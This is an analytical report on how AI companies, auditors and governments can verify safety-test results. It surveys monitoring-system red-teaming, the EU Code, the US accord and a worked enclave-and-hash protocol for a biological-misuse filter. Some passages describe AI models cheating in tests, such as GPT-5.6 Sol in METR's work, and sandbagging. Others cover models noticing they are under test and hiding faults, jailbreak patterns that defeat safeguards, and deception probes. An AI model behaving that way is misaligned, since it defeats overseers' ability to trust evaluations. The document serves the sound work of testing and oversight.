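None of the four November assessments appears to have produced a public report by early December, but earlier work with deep access did produce one. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, which OpenAI says it has patched in its production safeguards. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received 61 pages, while the public got a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed from the summary.

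Government testers have had similar results. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), OpenAI says American and British institutes found weaknesses in its safeguards, which it then fixed. The American team at first thought the flaws it had found were useless to an attacker, and realised otherwise only after further analysis. A test with a fixed list of steps would probably have ended before that analysis.

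Some of METR's published work covers whole companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided their most capable internal models, including the models' reasoning. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR has also published an assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic in October 2026. These studies address questions that a single test can't, but they don't provide what B wants from A, which is certification of a particular test result.

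### Who can afford to be independent?

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or free use of its models, and says that payment never depends on the findings. METR accepts no pay for its evaluations, though METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* acknowledges that companies give it access and free use of their models. METR says its money comes from donations. Even so, David Sacks, a former White House adviser, has questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

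Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting company Accenture raises a more obvious problem of financial independence. Each expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and Anthropic will fund Accenture's evaluation work directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the two already had a joint business group. More than 100 AI researchers signed a letter saying that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a condition Accenture appears to fail. Anthropic says that governments or a shared fund should pay in the long run, which would be better.

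An evaluator that refuses payment still depends on the company for access, so it has a reason to be lenient, as does a rival that expects another round of testing. METR warns that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol that depended on non-public information, although the two had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for secrets. METR therefore says that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies, and at AAL-3 it would require that someone other than the audited company pay for the audit.

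METR also appears in most of the examples so far. This is understandable because few organisations have comparable experience, but a blind spot at METR could affect the evidence about several companies at once. Relying on METR also gives one organisation access to several companies' secrets. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Such rules reduce leaks, but researchers cannot forget one company's training methods when they start work for another.

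### What each approach can settle

A's statement about its filter contains five claims, and it is fairly clear which are better checked by an auditor with deep access and which by a sealed test of the kind Google piloted.

| Claim | Auditor with deep access | Sealed test |
|---|---|---|
| Which model the evaluator tested | Can check files and settings, but may depend on A's records | Can prove it, if the hash covers the whole system and the enclave is secure |
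| Which test ran | Can read the questions and scoring code, and repeat a sample | Can prove which code and questions the enclave used |
| Whether A reported every result | Can search logs and ask staff, but may miss deliberate concealment | Covers only runs inside the enclave |
| Whether A later uses or releases the same model | Needs to return, or to monitor A continuously | Needs a later comparison of hashes |
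| Whether the test was hard enough | Can judge this, within the limits of its skill and time | Cannot show this |

For the first two claims, the sealed test gives B better evidence, because B doesn't have to trust anyone's account of what happened. Deep access is better for the third, but its advantage is limited because a secret run on a rented server would leave few traces in the records A shows its auditor. Brundage and his co-authors think auditors could reliably detect such runs only at levels of auditing that don't exist yet. Keeping B's questions secret avoids part of the problem, as it did in Google's pilot.

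Neither approach settles the fourth claim on the day of the test. Someone has to compare hashes again when A releases the model, which is easy to arrange and needs much less access than the original audit.

The last claim is the best reason to give an auditor access. The auditor can run B's requests through the filter, write new ones after seeing the answers, and test the model with the filter off. B then has to trust the auditor's judgement instead of A's.

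## Standards, laws and pledges that could make a protocol common

B can use the kind of check it prefers only if A agrees, and companies have so far negotiated each arrangement separately. A common protocol would spread faster if a law required it, a standard described it or customers insisted on it. Since 2025, governments, companies and researchers have produced several documents that could help this happen. None of the published ones requires a company to let outsiders verify a safety test by confidential or cryptographic means. Two recommend enclaves, but mainly to stop people from stealing or leaking a model.

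### What evaluators get under the EU Code

The European Union has gone furthest in writing down what outside evaluators should receive. Its AI Act imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic" risks, such as helping people to build weapons or launch large cyberattacks. The European Commission (2025) has published a Code of Practice explaining how to meet these duties. Companies that don't sign the Code must still comply with the Act in other ways. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can enforce the rules from 2 August 2026, for example by demanding access to a model or recalling it.

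A company that signs the Code promises to have independent outsiders test such a model, in addition to its own staff. It has to give them:

- adequate access, which can include the model's activations, its private reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards
- information, such as the standing instructions to the model, relevant training data and the results of past tests
- enough time, with 20 business days as the example for most tests
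- enough computing power and engineering support

Evaluators must have expertise in the risk they are testing for, have secure systems of their own, and agree to protect commercial secrets. The tests must also measure how well safeguards withstand people trying to get around them. If A signed the Code, an evaluator who sent A's filter only blunt requests would not meet this standard.

The Code also protects B's side of the mutual privacy problem, although evaluators can't check whether signatories comply. A signatory may not store or analyse what evaluators send to the model, or the model's answers, without the evaluators' express permission. So a company with a retention rule like the one Anthropic introduced in 2026 would need each evaluator's consent before applying it to these tests.

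In the security part of the Code, the European Commission says signatories should use attested enclaves "as appropriate" to keep unauthorised people away from unreleased weights while a model is running. In the terms for evaluators, it does not ask companies to use the same hardware to prove which model they tested. But a company that already runs its unreleased models in enclaves has done much of the engineering for a sealed test, so the security rules may help verification more than the evaluation rules do.

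The promise of outside testing has two exceptions. A company can skip it if the new model is at least as safe as an earlier one that went through the full process, judging by benchmark scores and known differences between the two. A company can also skip outside testing if it searches early for testers, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified. In that case, it only has to take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, which leaves some room for a half-hearted search.

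The Code defines an independent evaluator as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and is free from its control. This definition does not exclude competitors, so B could qualify. Accenture might find it harder to qualify because of its joint investment with Anthropic.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared these terms with what companies gave outside testers in 2025. Much of the information comes from the companies' own survey answers.

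| Company and model | Longest continuous access before release | Evaluators' prompts | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not given | Not stored | By evaluators, after company review |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Two to three weeks | Not stored, if evaluators ask and it is feasible | By evaluators, but tests done before release need approval |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Three to five weeks | Not stored, unless evaluators agree to share them | Google's staff wrote the reports |
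| xAI, Grok 4 | More than five weeks | Not stored | By evaluators, after company review |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Not given | Not stored | By evaluators, without approval once the model is out |

The institute found no mention of such testing for the Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba models in its comparison. OpenAI's evaluators had less time than the Code's example of 20 business days (four weeks). xAI gave the most time but did not name its evaluators, so outsiders cannot ask them to confirm the terms. All five companies had some policy against keeping prompts, which suggests that evaluators could get this promise fairly easily even before enforcement began. Evaluators would need a new protocol to get proof that a company keeps the promise.

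CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the Code's safety chapter may shape expectations outside Europe. If it does, the clause on prompts would be a good place to start, because an enclave could let evaluators check that the clause is being followed instead of relying on a promise.

### RUSI's framework for secure access

Companies that agree in principle to outside testing can still disagree about what "adequate access" means. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) tried to make such disagreements easier to settle in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, with support from Google and contributions from 39 experts. They found no shared international standard for giving outsiders access to leading models, and described companies' decisions as ad hoc.

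The framework by Hurel and colleagues adopts the three access levels of Charnock and colleagues and rates the security risks of each. An evaluator who can only send prompts poses a medium risk of theft, because someone could train a copy on the model's answers. Permission to read the model's internals raises the risk of theft to high. Permission to change them creates a high risk of tampering, such as removing safeguards or planting a hidden trigger. The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative and hope to refine with evidence from real evaluations.

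To prevent theft, they recommend that developers use enclaves, "confidential inference systems" and environments that do not allow anyone to export data. This comes close to recommending a sealed test, but it covers only half of the problem. The listed risks include stolen weights, leaked passwords and accounts that stay open too long, but not a developer reading an evaluator's secret questions.

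Some of the recommended controls would make that easier. Hurel and colleagues suggest logging and reviewing evaluators' sessions and having the developer examine their query patterns. A signatory to the EU Code could do this only with the evaluator's permission. An enclave could meet both A's need to detect copying and B's need for secrecy. A program inside it could limit the number and length of answers and keep an encrypted log that opens only if both companies agree or an arbitrator orders it.

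Hurel and colleagues also recommend non-compete clauses to protect intellectual property. A rival such as B could hardly sign one, so their framework better suits an independent auditor. Under their plan for the future, which is still only a proposal, developers, evaluators and governments would agree on common terms, set shared rules for granting and ending access, and exchange information about security incidents.

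### The White House accord and its dates

The main US agreement on outside auditing is a pledge called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is President Trump's preferred name for AI. Trump and the leaders of six companies signed it on 29 September 2026. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which later White House statements list as SpaceX. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an external auditor or evaluator assesses it independently, and a board committee oversees the other three layers.

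A's filter would be within the scope of such an audit, because the accord covers controls on biological threats. But the auditor could test it in almost any way. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord has no technical standards for what auditors must test, no penalties, and no federal agency in charge of compliance. Without shared standards, two auditors could examine similar filters at A and B and produce results that can't be compared.

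The original text had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and accepted some, which Stan (2026), in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, sets out:

| Date | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own to check that its models are safe |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
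| 31 December 2026 | Say how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent board committee to review whether it is keeping to the accord |

The last commitment is weaker than the rest, because companies only "will aim to" hold the board meeting by then, according to the White House, as quoted in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. There is also no date by which the auditors must finish their work. OpenAI could plausibly say it has already met the auditor deadline, since the accord allows an "auditor or evaluator" and the company signed agreements with outside assessors in November.

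The January standards are internal, so the six companies could each adopt a different one. A common protocol is more likely to come from another part of the accord, in which the companies promise, without a deadline, to meet regularly and develop standards and best practices together.

In 2023 leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to President Biden, including external security testing. After Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked 16 signatories whether they would keep them. *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* reports that only some explicitly said yes, and that Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. The article also mentions some progress, such as more adversarial testing, but can't establish that the pledge caused it. Companies seem to keep such promises most readily when they already planned to do what they promised.

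One advantage of the 2026 accord is that a task force is following up on it. In October, El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* found nothing that gave the task force a role in enforcing the pledge, but two months later the task force had persuaded all six companies to accept dates. The accord also says it may make sense to turn these steps into law as the technology develops, according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. But El Cronista reported in October that Trump had ruled out federal AI regulation.

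### A government test with unpublished rules

The US government also tests models itself. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order asking companies to voluntarily submit their most powerful models up to 30 days before release. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that the order also tells federal agencies to develop tests of models' hacking abilities. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) describes the focus as cybersecurity and national security, not AI safety more broadly. A's biological filter might therefore get little attention.

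In August, Axios reported that the White House would not publish the detailed framework for these tests. In *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, Londoño (2026) objects that outsiders will not know which companies it covers, what criteria the testers use or who the government's "trusted partners" are. The results will also be secret, so people may suspect that a model passed because the testers overlooked a flaw or favoured a political ally, or that it failed because they were biased against its developer, and independent researchers would have no way to check.

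In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups asked Trump to publish the framework. The signatories ranged from the left-leaning Center for American Progress to the conservative Americans for Prosperity. They said that a framework known only to the largest companies disadvantages smaller and open-source developers.

There is a good case for keeping part of such a framework secret. Londoño accepts that some details could help people carry out cyberattacks, and the 28 groups accept that confidentiality or national security may justify withholding parts of it. The government also has the same reason as B to keep its questions from developers.

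That last reason does not justify hiding the rules from the public, however, because the companies under test are the ones with a motive to exploit the rules, and they presumably know at least some of them already. In Google's double-blind pilot, the questions were secret but the procedure was public, so outsiders could at least point out its weaknesses. The government could likewise publish its definitions, procedure and general criteria while withholding the prompts.

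It could publish a hash of the parts that have to stay secret, with a random string added to prevent guessing. An inspector or a congressional committee that later saw the full text could then confirm which rules were in force when officials approved a given model. The hash would prevent officials from quietly rewriting the rules afterwards, but it would not show that they had applied the rules fairly.

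### From a research agreement to a standard

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, signed an agreement with OpenMined in March 2026. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes joint research on evaluations in which the data, the model or the test questions have to stay confidential. The findings are meant to inform voluntary standards and best practices.

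This agreement is the clearest sign of official interest in the kind of protocol that A and B need, but it covers only research. The announcement doesn't name any AI developer that will take part or give a date for results. CAISI is learning how to run confidential tests, but it has no role in the June executive order, as Axios' *AI+ Government* notes. The order puts a different agency in charge of testing.

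A formal standard with detailed instructions probably won't arrive soon. NIST has proposed a draft standard on testing AI, but intends it as a general framework without specific technical methods. After handing over the draft, NIST expects to have no more influence on the final version than any ordinary contributor. In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum asked for a separate appendix on advanced general-purpose models. Instructions for confidential tests would fit well there.

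The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body for leading AI companies, so it could spread a protocol among them without waiting for a law. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) already describes what B wants, which it calls confirmation. In one form, an assessor reruns the developer's tests with the same prompts and scoring rules, usually focusing on results that are surprising or close to a danger threshold. The forum says this is often difficult because the assessor needs a near-identical model and full records of the original test. Exact repetition may be impossible if it depends on secrets or equipment that the company can't safely share.

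Enclaves and hashes would help with both difficulties, but the forum's report mentions neither. It recommends giving assessors only the minimum information they need, and lists secure testing environments as an area for further work. It presents its contents as current practice, not a standard. The forum's members could agree on a small next step, such as publishing a hash of every model they submit for outside testing. This would take almost no effort and reveal nothing about the model.

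Evaluators have their own bodies, including the new AI Evaluator Forum, which Hurel and colleagues name as one place where developers and evaluators could work out rules for secure access. Governments cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the EU, the United States, Britain and Singapore. In July 2026 the network completed its first guidance for outside evaluators, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). The AI Security Institute, Britain's member, expects such guidance to make different evaluators' results easier to compare. Singapore's institute, also a member, has direct experience of a double-blind test because it took part in Google's pilot.

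### Shared tools, shared questions and paying customers

Software can become a standard because people keep using it. Both pilots used PySyft, and CAISI has now chosen it too. Anyone can inspect the program. Staff time was the main bottleneck in both pilots, and a company whose lawyers and engineers have approved the program once should need less time for the next test. But if everyone relies on the same program, a single flaw could expose several companies' secrets, so part of the money saved should go towards independent security reviews.

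Sharing questions has similar advantages and drawbacks. Suppose six companies each test four models a year on MLCommons' private prompts, using 500 fresh ones each time so that nobody sees the same prompt twice. They would use up 12,000 prompts, the entire private set for one language, in a year. With double-blind tests, the companies could test all 24 models on the same 500 prompts, which would also make the scores comparable.

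If every company used the same 500 prompts, they would all miss any problems that those prompts don't reveal. OpenAI and Anthropic learned more from each other's tests in 2025 because each company had developed its own. It would therefore make sense to standardise the procedure (the hashes, the attestation and the form of the report) and let evaluators choose many of their own questions.

Somebody also has to pay for the auditors, the hardware and a supply of new test questions. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that leading AI companies pool money in an AI Assessment Fund, starting with a contribution from the Frontier Model Forum. The proposed fund could require grant recipients to use a common protocol, and it would make evaluators less dependent on any one company. But the companies would still be paying for their own evaluations, so the fund would need managers they can't dismiss.

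Customers could have more influence than any of these bodies. A hospital or bank that builds a service on A's model needs to know whether a failure is its own fault or A's, and Londoño argues that trustworthy evaluations help with this. The customer could require A to supply a signed test result and a hash of the tested system. An insurer could make the same demand before covering harm caused by the model, since a false claim about the filter would change the insurer's risk. Insurers' involvement is only a possibility for now, because neither the accord nor the Frontier Model Forum's report gives them any part in checking tests.

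Such a contract would also have to specify how A delivers the model, because a customer that queries A's servers has no file to hash. A would have to serve the model from an attested enclave or let an auditor inspect its servers without warning.

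## A worked protocol for two developers and an auditor

This illustrative protocol combines the methods described so far. Nobody is publicly known to have run it, and its numbers are invented unless a source is named. Company A has an unreleased checkpoint with a filter. Company B has 1,000 secret prompts that ask for help with biological weapons. They have chosen an auditor that sells no models. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes a similar arrangement on a larger scale, in which AI companies give their private tests to outside organisations that run them on many models and share only the results.

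| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1. Scope | A, B and the auditor agree on the claim, the pass mark and who learns what |
| 2. Design review | The auditor reads the prompts and checks the scoring |
| 3. Registration | The auditor logs hashes of the model, prompts and code in public |
| 4. Rehearsal | A and B debug their code on mock files |
| 5. Approval | A and B sign the code and check the enclave's attestation |
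| 6. Run | The enclave runs the test and signs the result |
| 7. Result | The auditor reviews the transcripts and publishes the result |
| 8. Deletion | The enclave shuts down, leaving only sealed copies for disputes |
| 9. Product check | The auditor compares the released system with the registered hash |

### Agreeing on the claim and the prompts

A fixed test must be able to settle A's claim. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, propose limiting such claims to behaviour, such as refusing detailed help with biological weapons, that an evaluator can judge on test cases it controls. They also want someone other than the developer to set a minimum pass mark, which the contract can raise but not lower.

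Suppose the claim is that fewer than 2 percent of prompts like B's get a usable answer. A passes if the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval is below 2 percent. With 1,000 prompts, that allows at most 11 failures.

The auditor then reviews the methodology. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends using varied questions and checking automatic grading against human judgement on a representative sample. But it expressly excludes tests of safeguards, the kind of test A and B are running.

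OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) advises testing a safeguard with the strongest attack the relevant attacker could credibly mount on a stated budget. Britain's AI Security Institute did this with GPT-5.5. Its experts found one attack pattern that worked on all the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied, then built software that reapplied the pattern at every turn of a conversation. B's fixed list can't adapt like that, so the agreement should state that the result covers single prompts only. The auditor could also spend a few days attacking the filter by hand and report those results separately.

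The auditor adds 200 harmless biology questions, because a filter that blocks everything would otherwise pass. Developer A fails if the filter blocks more than 5 percent of them.

### Registering one run

A bundles the weights, filter, settings and software, and computes a hash of the bundle. B does the same with its prompts and scoring code, plus a long random string. The auditor publishes both hashes in a log with a date and a run number. From then on the run counts. If either company stops it without a technical reason the auditor accepts, the auditor records that company as having defaulted.

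Registration has to come first because of luck. Suppose A has 27 versions of its filter, each of which lets through 1.2 percent of such prompts. A test of 1,000 prompts would find 12 failures on average, but some versions would do better by chance. If X is the number of failures in one test and the 27 results are independent, the average for the luckiest version is

Σ P(X > k)²⁷ ≈ 5.7, summing over k = 0, 1, 2, …

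A could therefore truthfully publish a failure rate of just under 0.6 percent, half the real one, without improving anything. The effect would be smaller if the versions tended to fail on the same prompts.

Registration alone doesn't prevent this, since A could register all 27 versions and publicise the best. Singh and colleagues recommended that Chatbot Arena ban companies from withdrawing scores and set a public limit on private variants, for example three at a time. A and B can be stricter by allowing only one version per registration and publishing every result.

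The registered version doesn't have to be the final one. OpenAI gave outside assessors early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the launch candidates, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). A could register an early checkpoint for an early warning of problems and the launch candidate for the final verdict, as long as the log shows which is which.

### Preparing the machine

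For the rehearsal, A supplies a mock model with the same interface as the real one, and B supplies 20 mock prompts. Each company debugs its code on the other's mock files. They then exchange the real code, with secret passages blacked out, and sign it. The blacked-out passages can use only approved functions.

They rent the enclave from a cloud company that owns neither the model nor the prompts, and the chip maker verifies the attestation. Once both companies have checked the attestation, they send their encrypted files. The approved program hashes each file and stops if a hash differs from the one in the log, so A can't register one model and send another.

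The program must also record enough to replay the run exactly. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* finds that everything that affects rounding is fixed before a run begins, except the batch size, which can be recorded as one whole number per step. A and B each contribute a random number, and the program combines them into the seed for the model's word choices, so neither company can pick a favourable seed.

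### Twelve failures

The enclave runs the prompts and the scoring program counts 12 failures, or 1.2 percent. The usual formula for a margin of error works badly this close to zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) points out that its interval shrinks towards nothing as the rate approaches zero, so a test with no failures would appear to prove that the filter never fails. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval for pass-or-fail tests:

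(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 0.012, n is 1,000 and z is 1.96. The numerator is 0.0139 ± 0.0070 and the denominator is 1.0038, so the interval runs from 0.7 to 2.1 percent. A missed the pass mark by one prompt. With no failures, the interval would have run from 0 to 0.4 percent.

This formula treats the prompts as independent. If B wrote 50 questions and disguised each in 20 ways, they are not independent, because a filter that misses one version of a question will probably miss others. Suppose the correlation between versions of the same question is 0.2. The 1,000 prompts are then equivalent to 1,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.2), or about 208, independent prompts, and the interval widens to between 0.4 and 3.8 percent. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) reports that allowing for related trials typically made the intervals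 in its experiments about four times as wide. The auditor should settle the formula during the design review, before anyone knows whom it will favour.

### What a count reveals and what it hides

Both companies receive the number of failures, which can take 1,001 values and so carries at most about 10 bits of information. If A gave the transcripts to B, its competitor, they could carry about 850,000 times as much. A thousand answers of 500 tokens each contain 500,000 tokens, and each token can carry up to 17 bits if the model chooses from about 130,000 possible tokens. The transcripts could therefore carry 8.5 million bits, or roughly a megabyte.

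But from the count alone, B can't tell whether the 12 answers contained working instructions or facts from a school textbook, whether they came from one weakness or 12, or whether the scoring program made mistakes. B would also miss any cheating like that of GPT-5.6 Sol in METR's tests.

The auditor therefore reads all 12 failures and a random sample of the passes inside the enclave. It then adds three facts to the count: how serious the worst answer was on a three-point scale, how many separate weaknesses the failures came from, and whether the scoring was reliable. With at most 12 weaknesses, these facts have 3 × 12 × 2 = 72 possible combinations, so they add only about 6 bits. The pass-or-fail result on the harmless questions adds one more bit.

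A also needs to know what to fix. Showing A the 12 prompts would spoil them, and A could tune its filter to block those 12 and little else. The auditor can instead describe the weakness in general terms, such as that requests disguised as fiction get through. This reveals part of B's method, so B has to agree to it in step 1.

The public gets the claim, the pass mark, the count, the interval, the hashes and the auditor's three facts. According to the AI Security Institute, Canada's AI safety institute recommends this kind of "selective disclosure", in which evaluators explain a test's purpose and method but withhold dangerous datasets and details of successful attacks.

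### When small answers add up

The ten-bit count is harmless only if B can't rerun parts of its test and see the count each time. Otherwise, B could run the first 500 prompts, subtract to get the count for the other 500, and keep halving every group that contained a failure. After at most 87 reruns, B would know exactly which 12 prompts get past A's filter, without seeing a transcript.

A more efficient search would need fewer runs. There are about 2 × 10²⁷ ways to choose 12 prompts out of 1,000, so identifying the right 12 takes about 91 bits. At 10 bits a run, B would need at least ten runs to be sure of finding them. A and B therefore agree on one full run and at most one re-test, with no counts for parts of the test. This limit also protects B, because with more runs A could adjust its filter between them and learn what the prompts are about from how the results change.

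The limit has to cover all of A's evaluators together. If three competitors each tested the same checkpoint and pooled their results, they would learn more than A had agreed to reveal to any one of them.

### Deleting the files without losing the evidence

When the run ends, the enclave shuts down and destroys its keys. Schnabl and colleagues start each customer's session in a new enclave with wiped memory and no permanent storage, and A and B can do the same for each test.

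The parties need to keep some records to settle disputes. Before shutting down, the enclave encrypts the transcripts and gives each of the three parties part of the key. Any two parts can decrypt the transcripts, but only in a new enclave that shows them to the auditor alone. A has to keep its model bundle and B its prompts, because a hash is useless without the original file. The contract should count a lost bundle as a failed test. A year after the model's release, all three parties delete what they hold.

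The auditor also checks whether someone broke into the enclave and altered the transcripts. It picks 60 prompts at random and runs them again on another maker's hardware. If 5 percent of the transcripts were altered and replay is exact, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95 percent

A could change the verdict by altering fewer than 50 transcripts. If the filter failed 21 times and A hid ten of those failures, the reported count would fall to 11 and A would pass. Re-running 60 transcripts would catch this less than half the time, and the auditor would need to re-run about 260 to be 95 percent sure of catching it. For a test this small, the auditor should re-run all 1,000 if it has a fast machine.

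Sampling is more useful when each re-run is slow. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* describes software that runs on an ordinary processor and predicts the results of several NVIDIA chips down to the last bit, so an auditor wouldn't need the original type of chip. But the complete model used in its test had only 4 billion parameters.

If exact replay fails, the auditor can feed each recorded answer back into the model with the same seed and compare each token with the one the model would have chosen. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 98 percent of tokens match when both sides run the same model honestly.

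Karvonen and colleagues also found that methods that compare only fingerprints of a model's internal values can show that the model processed a text, but not that it wrote the text. A could write a refusal itself, feed it through the model and submit a valid fingerprint. Comparing tokens under a shared seed would usually expose this, because the model would have generated different words.

### Settling a dispute

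A missed the pass mark by one prompt, so it will probably object. MLPerf, MLCommons' contest for the speed of AI hardware and software, already has a way to handle such objections between rival companies. An older version of its rules requires every company that submits results to review at least one other submission. Objections are due by a fixed date and must cite the rule and the lines of code at issue. If discussion doesn't settle an objection, the companies vote, even on their own submissions, and a random number generator breaks a tie as a last resort.

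A and B would tie in any vote on a dispute, so the auditor decides. A has five working days to object and must name the rule it thinks the test broke. Since A can't see the prompts, it can ask the auditor to regrade the answers. The auditor should regrade passes as well as failures, without knowing how the program scored them. If the auditor regraded only the 12 failures, the failure count could only fall. But if the program had wrongly passed 0.5 percent of the other 988 answers, regrading those would add about five failures.

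If either company thinks the auditor made a mistake, a second auditor can investigate. MLPerf similarly appoints an investigator with no conflict of interest when someone challenges a published result. The investigator writes a brief confidential report that includes the accused company's response.

A and B should not copy the MLPerf rule that lets companies withdraw results shortly before publication. That rule may be tolerable in a speed benchmark, but in a safety test it would allow the selective reporting that registration is meant to prevent.

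A may also have a fair argument for asking for a re-test. A filter with a true failure rate of 1.2 percent meets A's claim but has only a 46 percent chance of passing, because a test of 1,000 prompts leaves so much uncertainty. A second attempt with no added conditions would raise that chance to 71 percent, but it would also raise the chance of passing a filter with a true failure rate of 2 percent from about 2 to 4 percent.

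A better rule is to test 1,000 fresh prompts and combine both results. The Wilson interval for 2,000 prompts stays below 2 percent if there are no more than 27 failures. A has already had 12, so it can have up to 15 more. A filter with a true failure rate of 1.2 percent would stay within that limit about 85 percent of the time. The auditor publishes both results and does not allow a third attempt.

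If A changes the filter, it needs to register the result as a new system, and the old result stays in the log. B can reuse the same prompts, since A has never seen them, unless the auditor's hints have revealed too much about them.

*EigenAI* (2026) points out that without exact replay, checking whether two outputs are equal can't settle a dispute. A and B would therefore also have to agree in advance how large a difference counts as cheating.

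### Checking the product

When A releases its model, the auditor hashes the system on A's servers and compares it with the registered hash. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests having an enclave do this at both evaluation and deployment, and estimated that the technology was then one to four years away. It says the comparison would be possible without enclaves, but easier to fake.

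The hashes will often differ for innocent reasons, such as a corrected setting. When they do, A explains the change, and the auditor runs B's prompts on the released version. Reusing the same 1,000 prompts makes the comparison more sensitive, because the auditor can see whether the new version gives an answer that the old one blocked. The auditor should return unannounced a few times a year, since A can change the system the day after an inspection.

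### Which problems remain

| Problem | Step that addresses it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A releases a different model | 3 and 9 | Changes between inspections |
| The prompts are weak | 2 | The limits of the auditor's skill |
| Repeated runs reveal too much | 1 and 3 | Several evaluators could pool their results |
| Someone breaks into the enclave | 5 and the re-runs | Re-runs can expose a false result but can't undo a leak |
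| A disputes a bad result | 1, 3 and 7 | A can refuse to take part next time |
| The model behaves differently when tested | None | Nearly all of the problem |
| A never registers a model it expects to fail | None | Only a law or customers could change this |

A model can notice that it is being tested even when the test is secret. A thousand requests about pathogens in a row are an obvious clue, and mixing in 200 harmless questions disguises this only a little. The AI Security Institute saw an AI agent work out that it was in a test environment from the setup and from what it knew about the institute's work. Counting failures can't solve this because, as Seth and Sankarapu explain, a model that hides a fault during the test produces the same record as a model without the fault.

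Reading the model's reasoning helps somewhat. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when a high score might lead OpenAI to restrict it, and the model still answered correctly. But OpenAI reports that in 52 percent of samples, the model's reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs of awareness that this was a test. B's count would not have shown this, but an auditor with access to the reasoning could report it.

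Inside the enclave, the auditor could also run a probe, a small program that looks for signs of deception in a model's activations. Seth and Sankarapu cite probes that caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones. On 1,000 honest transcripts, that rate would produce about ten false alarms, nearly as many as the failures in this test. The auditor would have to read every flagged transcript, and A could train its next model to satisfy the probe.
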